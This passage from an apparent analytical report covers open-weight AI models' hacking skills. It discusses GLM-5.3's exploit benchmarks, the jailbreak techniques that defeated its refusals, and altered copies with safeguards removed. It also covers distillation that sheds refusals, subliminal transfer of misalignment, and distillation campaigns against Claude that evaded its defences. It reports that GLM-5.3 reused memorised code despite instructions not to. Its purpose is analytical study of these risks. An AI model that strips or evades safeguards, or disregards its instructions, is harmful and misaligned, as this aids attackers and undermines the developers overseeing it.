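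The higher estimate also makes it less certain that the lag is shrinking, because six to seven months falls within AISI's ranges for both 2025 and 2026. The 2026 range comes from only two open models.

### Fifty exploits and fifty-six

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410.

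These are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain it, assume that every attempt is independent and that both models have the same true success rate. The best estimate of that rate is 106 successes in 820 attempts, or p = 0.129. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between two groups of 410 attempts, is then:

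√(p(1 − p)(1/410 + 1/410)) = √(0.129 × 0.871 × 2/410) ≈ 0.023

So a difference of about 2.3 points would be unremarkable, and the observed difference is only about 0.6 times that. Two equally skilled models would differ by at least the observed amount in about half of all such tests. But this doesn't prove that the models are equal, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview. A 6-point lead would make Mythos Preview's success rate about 50% higher than GLM-5.3's.

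The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the attempts were not independent. With 41 flaws and 410 attempts, each model presumably made ten attempts at each flaw. A model that has failed nine times on one flaw will probably fail the tenth time, so the tenth attempt adds little information. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. If ρ were 0.5, an invented figure, the variance would be 5.5 times as large. The 410 attempts would then be worth about 75 independent ones, and the standard error would grow from 2.3 points to about 5.5. Both models attempted the same flaws, which cancels some of this extra uncertainty, but only if the same flaws are easy or hard for both.

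The totals also don't show how many different flaws GLM-5.3 can exploit. It could have reached fifty successes by exploiting five flaws every time and the other 36 never, or by exploiting all 41 at least once. This matters because attackers can try again. If GLM-5.3 had the same 12.2% chance on every attempt at every flaw, at least one of ten attempts on a given flaw would succeed about 73% of the time. If all its successes came from the same five flaws, ten attempts would still fail against the rest.

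Anthropic's other test asked models to take control of the execution of open-source programs, across 100 tasks. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. Vonk reports that Anthropic interprets this as crossing a threshold. GLM-5.3's result is weak evidence for that on its own, because if each model tried each task once, two equally skilled models would split four successes to none by chance about 12% of the time. The interpretation is more convincing alongside the other tests, in which GLM-5.3 also did far better than GLM-5.2.

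CAISI's September results show a wider gap between GLM-5.3 and the best US models. Vonk reports CAISI's ExploitBench scores as 61.1% for GLM-5.3 and 100% for the best US model, and its ExploitGym scores as 9.4% and 44.4%. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model from April, while CAISI compared it with the best models US companies had by September, so GLM-5.3 can be close to Mythos Preview and still be well behind the leaders.

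Both organisations tested the US models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the scores compare underlying skill, not what an ordinary customer could get from a US model.

Some of Anthropic's evidence comes from researchers working with the model rather than from scores. One researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's makers. In another session, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, built a working attack from a known Chrome flaw in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 of computing at Z.ai's prices. Because experts ran these demonstrations and chose the targets, the results show that such attacks are possible but not how often an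 unskilled user would succeed.

The security company Irregular tested the published model independently. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

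Irregular also found that memorisation may have inflated some scores. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, but the model had often memorised the original code during training and could compare the two versions. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly told it not to. Closed models also used memorised code, so this may not favour GLM-5.3 in a comparison, but it could make any of these models look better at finding flaws than they would be in unfamiliar software.

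### A July finding overtaken in August

CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, only weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared, and published a summary on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). In the full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the model was probably the best open-weight model at hacking at release, about equal to Opus 4.6 but well below the strongest closed US models. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

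Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after that summary. According to the announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the new model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* also reports that Z.ai kept the same underlying model. The table combines Z.ai's model card scores, which Cornelißen lists, with scores from CAISI and Anthropic.

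| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known vulnerabilities | Z.ai | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits for V8 | Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitBench | CAISI | 21.4% | 61.1% |
| ExploitGym: score with a two-hour limit | Z.ai | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym: score with a six-hour limit | Z.ai | 39 | 130 |
| Taking control of open-source programs | Anthropic | 0% | 4% |

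CAISI may have counted ExploitBench attempts differently in July and September, which could explain some of the increase in its scores. But Z.ai's figures for the same test also more than double. Japan's AI safety institute independently found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

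CAISI's July finding was accurate for GLM-5.2, the model it tested, but within weeks it no longer described what Z.ai's open models could do. A regulator that reassessed models only when a developer released a new base model would have skipped GLM-5.3, which didn't have one. That rule may seem reasonable because pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of development.

People who had already downloaded GLM-5.2 could train it further too. Its weights contained the knowledge on which Z.ai built GLM-5.3's skills, though other teams might lack Z.ai's methods and computing power. CAISI tested the model as published, whereas OpenAI had fine-tuned private versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as good at hacking as it could make them. For an open-weight model, OpenAI's kind of test gives a better estimate of how capable it could become with further training, although a later training method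 could still go beyond what the test found.

Z.ai called the new hacking skills "emergent" and said they had developed faster than it expected. But Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The surprise seems to have been how far the gains extended into exploiting flaws. The model's score for finding flaws on CyberGym rose by 7 points, while its score for building V8 exploits on ExploitBench rose by 30. The difference is partly because GLM-5.2 already scored 77% on CyberGym, which left less room to improve. In relative terms the gains were closer, with GLM-5.3 failing about 32% fewer CyberGym tasks than GLM-5.2 and missing about 40% fewer of the available points on ExploitBench.

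### How well GLM-5.3's safeguards held

Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters. Only the training still applies when someone downloads the weights and runs the model themselves.

Whether the model refuses a task depends heavily on how it is presented. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require the same kind of skill without stating a harmful aim. GLM-5.3 also refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks. A user may therefore not need an altered copy for much of this work.

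Anthropic also tested whether simple techniques could get past GLM-5.3's refusals. In simulated scenarios, Fasano and colleagues found that the safeguards failed between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the technique. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers ran 50 trials per technique, so the true failure rate for the least effective technique could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 76%.

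The contrast with Claude is partly due to access. Vonk points out that two of the three techniques are impossible with Claude because people can reach it only through Anthropic's servers. Claude resisted the one technique that was possible with both models, so its refusals also held up better in a direct comparison.

Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk criticises them for leaving out the two weeks Z.ai spent on testing and hardening, but he sees no contradiction between the two accounts, since Z.ai may well have strengthened refusals that other people could then remove. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model after release.

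### Altered copies on Hugging Face

People began to put altered copies of GLM-5.3 online within days. The best available count of altered copies covers all models and predates GLM-5.3's release. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter *Transformer*, reports that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July carried labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The count relies on the uploaders' own labels, so it would miss unlabelled altered copies and include copies whose makers had tried to remove the refusals and failed. Many of the 6,500 may be small models of little use for attacks.

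Hugging Face forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In early October it took down the altered copy of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for attacks. In November Stokel-Walker found that other altered copies were still available, including some also advertised for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one and not the others.

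The policy is hard to apply because it depends on what a model's maker designed it to do. An altered copy that answers everything will also answer requests for malicious code, but its maker may have wanted to study refusals, write violent fiction or stop a model from rejecting harmless questions. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that altering a model just turns it into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 work traced refusals largely to a single direction in a model's activity, said he felt torn about whether sites should host such models.

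Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can alter models themselves, but thinks it makes a difference when a large site offers altered models to everyone. He is right, because many people who can run a model can't modify one. GLM-5.3's size already excludes some of them, since its weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware. However, people can rent that hardware by the hour, and the smaller Flash version needs less.

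### The dispute over open weights

Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not control those tools. Glasswing gave access to defenders Anthropic had chosen, so a volunteer who maintains widely used software could easily have been left out.

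A downloaded model has other advantages for defenders. AISI points out that organisations can run it without sending data to the developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Hugging Face needed one in July, when it tried to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. Boudier (2026) writes in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that the company first used leading models through commercial services, and that this did not work. Such an investigation involves submitting large amounts of real attack data, which can look much like an attack. Boudier advises security teams to have an open model running on their own machines before they need it. Hugging Face earns its money from open models, but the incident is still an example of defenders needing one.

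Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but object that it significantly increases what malicious actors can do. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI president Greg Brockman publicly warned about open-weight models with leading hacking skills. In November, George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called altered models "certainly problematic".

The strongest warnings come from companies with something to gain. Anthropic doesn't publish its weights and competes with GLM-5.3, which is much cheaper, and it ends its analysis by asking governments to test the model's successors. Vonk observes that such a request can be both sincere and commercially convenient. This is a good reason to check Anthropic's findings, and others have done so in part. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", and Irregular and the Japanese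 institute also found large gains. The finding that GLM-5.3 nearly equals Mythos Preview still depends on Anthropic's tests, as do the safeguard failure rates.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, questions how much harm has followed the release. By 6 October, more than a month later, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

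How much it weakens that case depends on how often one would expect such attacks and how quickly investigators would trace them. Suppose the release led to an average of one serious attack a week and investigators publicly traced each one immediately. The chance of hearing about none in the 39 days to 6 October would be e^(−39/7), or about 0.4%, so Lambert's observation is strong evidence against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks. With one attack a month, the chance would be about 27%, or about 72% if investigators traced only a quarter of the attacks by 6 October.

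Attacks are hard to trace to GLM-5.3 because Z.ai has no record of what attackers ask when they run the model on their own machines, and the resulting exploit may not show which model wrote it. Lambert's observation is therefore good evidence about dramatic, obvious harm but weak evidence about slower or hidden harm.

### Why nobody can undo the release

Until 28 August, Z.ai could have cancelled the release, extended the delay or dropped a security partner that misused the model. Publishing the weights ended those options. Z.ai can still improve the next version or change the service it runs, but it can't push a fix to copies on other people's computers, and users who prefer the old behaviour have no reason to install an update.

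A recall would also have to reach everyone with a copy. If 990 out of 1,000 people deleted theirs on request, any one of the remaining ten could put the model back online. The people most likely to keep a copy are those who want it for something Z.ai would not allow. *GLM-5.3*, the model's official download page, shows that Z.ai attached its own licence to the weights. A licence gives the company grounds to sue a business that breaks its terms, but it does little against anonymous users or people in countries where Z.ai can't enforce it.

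The danger from a permanent copy can still fall over time. Software makers had already fixed all 41 flaws in ExploitBench, so an exploit for one of them works only against people who have not updated their browsers. As defenders find and patch more flaws, including with GLM-5.3 itself, an unchanged copy will have fewer easy targets. But anyone with enough skill and computing power can now try to improve GLM-5.3. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score for building exploits without using a new base model.

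## Whether safety passes from teacher to student in distillation

Z.ai had the weights of GLM-5.2, so it could keep training them. A company can't do that with someone else's closed model, but it can distill the model's skills by training its own student on the model's answers. The student can gain much of the teacher's skill without gaining its refusals.

### How distillation works

The student's developers collect many prompts, such as programming problems, and send them to the teacher. They save the answers, usually throw out the bad ones, and train the student to make each remaining answer more probable, word by word. This works like ordinary fine-tuning, except that a model wrote the examples. If the answers include worked reasoning, the student learns to imitate the steps as well as the result.

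The student's size limits how much it can learn. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares several students of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

A student generally won't learn to refuse unless its training data include refusals. Answers to programming problems contain hardly any, because the teacher had no reason to decline. If the teacher does refuse a request, a company that wants the teacher's skills will probably discard the refusal as a failed answer. The student may still refuse because of its earlier training, but distillation fine-tunes it further on helpful answers. Such fine-tuning weakened refusals in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

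The teacher's filters and monitoring never pass to the student, which learns only from the teacher's text. But filters can limit which skills a rival can copy, since a blocked request produces no useful answer. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Z.ai tried to distill Claude Fable's hacking skills and gave up because of the model's safeguards. Z.ai's staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

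Blocking dangerous subjects may not be enough, however. Anthropic found that a distilled student could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the teacher's answers contained little about either. The student had learned general reasoning skills, which are useful in almost any field. The report gives no measurements for this finding, so the size of the effect is unclear.

### Safety losses in distilled models

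In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Huawei tested 32 open models from 13 families, using five collections of harmful requests and 4.6 million queries. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe response. Another AI model judged each response nine times, and the majority verdict counted. Some requests were plain, and others used known tricks for getting past refusals. The team also added text to steer the model towards complying, either at the end of the request or at the start of its reply.

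The family of models DeepSeek distilled from R1 was among the three least safe. Comparing individual students with the models they were built on gives a more mixed result.

| Original model | Requests | Position of the steering text | Attack success, original | Attack success, distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | AdvBench | End of the request | 7.9% | 58.6% |
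| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | SorryBench | End of the request | 16.1% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | SorryBench | Start of the reply | 36.5% | 37.3% |

The Llama student became more than seven times as likely to give an unsafe response in this test. The Qwen3 student became safer against one kind of attack and hardly changed against the other. A student built on Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights also resisted attacks that add text to the end of a request better than its original did. These results support the claim that simple distillation can severely damage safety but sometimes does no damage, which is weaker than Li and colleagues' conclusion that it systematically degrades safety. Some of the originals were also base models, which had no refusal training to lose.

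The scoring may exaggerate the Llama student's loss of safety. The researchers counted a response as unsafe if either the model's reasoning or its final answer was harmful. Distillation from R1 teaches a model to write out its reasoning, which gives it an extra way to fail. When Qwen3-32B, another model in the study, reasoned before answering SorryBench requests without steering text, 21.9% of its responses counted as unsafe, but only 13.3% of its final answers were unsafe. Counting the reasoning still makes sense for open models, since anyone who runs one can read its reasoning.

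The study also compared models with the same base but different post-training. Versions trained to reason were generally easier to trick through the wording of a request than ordinary chat versions, but they recovered better when an attacker had written the start of their reply. Post-training can also make a model much safer. With steering text at the end of the request, the original Qwen3-30B-A3B responded unsafely to 16.8% of SorryBench requests, compared with 2.0% for a later reasoning version.

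### Passing safety on deliberately

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer safety through distillation. Their teacher was SafeLM, a small model with 1.7 billion weights. Its makers had rewritten unsafe web pages in its pre-training data as safer text, refusals or educational articles. SafeLM's safety survives later fine-tuning unusually well, but the model is weak at almost everything else. The researchers wanted a student that was as robust as SafeLM but more capable.

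In the usual method, the student learns from answers that the teacher has written. Shang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher indicates, at each step, how probable it considers each possible next word. Training then reduces the difference between the two models' probabilities:

D = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability the student gives to word v, and q(v) is the teacher's. Suppose a reply to a harmful request can begin only with "Sure" or with "I", which opens a refusal. The student gives these words probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the teacher gives them 5% and 95%. D is then 0.8 ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.95), or about 1.91. If training moves the student to 10% and 90%, D falls to about 0.02. Because the student writes the text, training can correct mistakes that would never appear in the teacher's answers.

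The researchers combined this with ordinary instruction data, including safety examples, to preserve the student's other skills. They then fine-tuned every model on school mathematics problems and measured how often each complied with harmful requests. The table gives averages over four sets of harmful requests and four tests of general ability.

| Model and safety training | Harmful compliance before fine-tuning | After | General ability |
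|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with ordinary safety post-training added | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion weights), ordinary safety post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, distilled from SafeLM's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion), ordinary safety post-training | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.2, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1% |
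| Llama 3 (8 billion), ordinary safety post-training | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

The student trained on SafeLM's answers seemed almost as safe as SafeLM at first, but after fine-tuning it did slightly worse than a model that had never learned from SafeLM. On-policy distillation preserved much more of the safety, though less when the student came from a different model family. The choice of teacher also mattered. After on-policy distillation from a teacher with only ordinary safety training, fine-tuning raised the student's compliance to 15.8%.

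This is good evidence that some robustness can pass to a student, but weaker evidence about why the on-policy method works, because the two methods also used different formulas to compare the models' probabilities. The advantage over ordinary safety training disappeared when at least 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

The same approach can transfer a lack of dangerous knowledge. In another experiment, the teacher's developers had removed hazardous biology from its pre-training data. Its student scored 31.3% on a test of that knowledge and 32.0% after fine-tuning on mathematics. A different method, which tries to erase the knowledge from a finished model, gave a lower score of 28.1%, but that rose to 36.3% after the same fine-tuning. The distilled student's stability came with lower general ability, at 51.4% compared with 56.9%.

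On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for many possible words, and Shang and colleagues also used prompts from SafeLM's own safety training. Someone who secretly collects answers from a closed model normally gets only text, so they would have to use the method that failed to preserve safety in this experiment. They also may not want the student to learn the teacher's refusals. A developer that controls both models could use the on-policy method, although nobody knows how well it works at the scale of today's leading systems. The largest student in the study had 8 billion weights, and SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher.

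### Subliminal learning

Students can also acquire traits that are not visible in their training data, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. They told a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then had it write lists of numbers. After removing anything not in the required number format, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists. This raised how often the fresh copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%. Lists from a teacher with no instruction about owls did not have this effect.

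The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Although they removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the student's training data, the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

The effect mainly appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, and a simplified calculation explains why. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. The teacher's outputs change by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each weight affects each output. If the student learns to match the new outputs by reducing the squared error, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

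dᵀ(JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

This can't be negative, so copying the teacher's outputs on any subject tends to move the student's weights the same way as the teacher's. If the models started with different weights, the same outputs would correspond to different changes inside each model, and the guarantee would not hold. The calculation covers only a small step and a student that sees the teacher's exact outputs. The experiments show that the effect can be large when the student sees only text.

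Reading the training data may therefore not reveal what a student will learn from it. Cloud and colleagues had other AI models examine the data, but this did not reliably detect the traits. A developer would need to know which model wrote the data and test the student for the teacher's faults. This matters most when people train one derivative of an open model on the output of another, or when a company uses one version of its model to write training data for the next.

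Subliminal learning could in principle transmit either a harmful trait or a tendency to refuse. It is unlikely to explain much of what a rival gains by distilling Claude or GPT, because the rival normally starts from a different base model.

### Accusations of distillation between companies

OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese rivals of large-scale distillation in February 2026. In a memo to a US congressional committee, OpenAI said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had detected new methods designed to evade its defences.

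Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. In September, Anthropic published further counts, most of them much larger.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July |
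| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | None reported | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

These are Anthropic's own counts and cover different periods. Anthropic also gave a figure of 28.8 million for Alibaba in June, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. That figure covers 22 April to 5 June and overlaps with the September count, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice. An exchange is not necessarily a training example. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

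Anthropic also accuses Z.ai of collecting another US company's solutions to hacking exercises before releasing GLM-5.3, and of using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. If so, some of GLM-5.3's hacking skill came from American models, and it is less independent of them than its separate weights suggest. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview's exploit scores, but probably not by copying that model, since Anthropic saw no attempts to distill it.

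The evidence about the earlier GLM-5.2, which roughly matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, is less direct. Researchers at Graphistry, which had tested the model's security skills, suggested that it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios reports that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi offers another argument, that GLM-5.2 tends to identify itself as Claude. That fits the allegation but does not prove it, since the web contains many conversations with Claude that any developer might gather for pre-training.

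In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI supported part of the accusation in a joint advisory (2026), which lists Z.ai among six companies that distilled American models. CyberInsider reports the agencies' claim that by the middle of the year Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the two models Graphistry named. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

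### How much of a rival's progress distillation explains

The US agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Several outside analysts disagree. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress, because distillation can improve a model only so much and the companies also make real innovations (Chan). *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) says that data from leading models gives a student model an excellent start in reasoning, but is not the main source of Chinese progress.

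Epoch AI estimates that distillation might let a company reach broadly similar skills with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. That may not be enough to close the gap with Anthropic, which in 2025 spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere. A company that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still have to train its model by trial and error, as Z.ai did when it had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities.

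Data volume is probably not the main limit for the larger campaigns. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude, or about 7,700 for each of its 13 million exchanges. At that average length, Z.ai's 3.4 million exchanges would contain about 26 billion tokens, though much of that may not have been new training material.

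Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* predicted that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February count would have a negligible effect on the company's next model. It described Moonshot and MiniMax's use as much broader. The assessment predates Anthropic's September report, which attributes about eighty times as many exchanges to DeepSeek.

Nobody outside these companies knows how many of the answers they used or how much each model improved as a result. SCSP points out that test scores alone cannot separate a company's own progress from gains due to distillation. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one with the American models' answers and one without, and keep the rest of the training the same. Z.ai could run that comparison for GLM-5.3, but outsiders can't, because they don't have its training data.

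## Kimi K3.1 Pro and safeguards built to survive modification

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't stop other people from training away its refusals, but it can try to leave out dangerous skills so that altered copies are less useful to attackers. Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it launched on 23 October 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

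### From K3 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot had launched K3 in July. Before the company published the weights, the British and American testing bodies, AISI and CAISI, jointly tested the model's hacking skills. The table compares K3 with GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, and with the leading US models, run without their outer safeguards. The figures come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except the US models' average on ExploitBench, which the news site The Decoder reports.

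| Model | ExploitBench score | Average progress through The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | Step 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | Step 17 |
| Leading US models | 76% | Step 28.5 |

K3's 32% came from partial credit, since it did not fully exploit any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. The leading models fully exploited 20 on average. K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task, so only its lack of skill limited its results.

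Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, including practice in hundreds of kinds of work. The model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily during this training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot attributes some of this skill to security material mixed into the general text used for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. Moonshot attributes the rest to security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

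Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. This slightly overstates the case, since someone had included security tasks in the exercises. The cuts also came late, because K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights and so kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

### A sixth of the gain

Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored 90.5, which is 57.2 points above K3's 33.3. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The rest of the gain remained, probably because it depends on general programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and debugging, that Moonshot wanted to keep.

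The fraction of the gain that the cuts removed depends partly on the scoring. Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in any of three attempts, which compresses differences between high scores. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, p, and Moonshot scored K3 the same way, the score is 1 − (1 − p)³. Solving for p gives 54.4% for the version without cuts, 42.5% for the released model and 12.6% for K3. By this measure, the cuts removed about 12 of the 42 points gained over K3, or more than a quarter.

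The test may also be very small. Moonshot scored DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, at 85.7%. All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks in which the version without cuts solved 19, the released model 17, DeepSeek's model 18 and K3 7. They would also fit 42 tasks. If there were 21, the released K3.1 Pro solved only two fewer than the version without cuts, a difference that chance could easily produce. The result is therefore good evidence that most of the new skill survived the cuts, but weak evidence about how much they removed.

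Tests by an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, confirm the large rise from K3, as reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). K3.1 Pro scored 95% on the firm's version of CyberGym, up from 58% for K3, and 64% on an index of security skills, up from 41%. Artificial Analysis did not have the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro, so its scores don't measure the effect of the filtering.

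### Staying behind the leaders

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Reuters). It did not promise a harmless model. The company may also have had a legal motive, since China had proposed a week earlier to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware.

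Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro trails both DeepSeek's open model and closed models that have been public for at least three months. Artificial Analysis ranks K3.1 Pro above DeepSeek's model, with scores of 64% and 57% on its security index. Whether K3.1 Pro advanced the capabilities of open models therefore depends on the test.

Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). UK AISI then tested the model on new simulated networks with stronger defences than those it had used before. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 did about equally well on three of these networks, and that neither completed the hardest. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

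In June, Anthropic had given only selected defenders Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity filters. About five months later, anyone could download a model with comparable skill on these tests, despite Moonshot's cuts. AISI concludes that the lag between closed and open models has broadly held at four to seven months. The cuts did not visibly lengthen that lag, though they may have kept it from shrinking.

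A developer that promises only to stay behind the leaders can release steadily more dangerous models as the leaders improve. Moonshot argues that skills should spread gradually. Like Z.ai, it also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. These arguments don't set an absolute level of danger at which Moonshot would keep its weights private.

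### Tamper-resistant training

Developers can also leave the skill in the model and make the safeguard harder to remove. Ordinary refusal training is fragile because it changes little of what the model has learned. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. The best-known method, TAR, appeared in 2024. A related method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes a harmful request.

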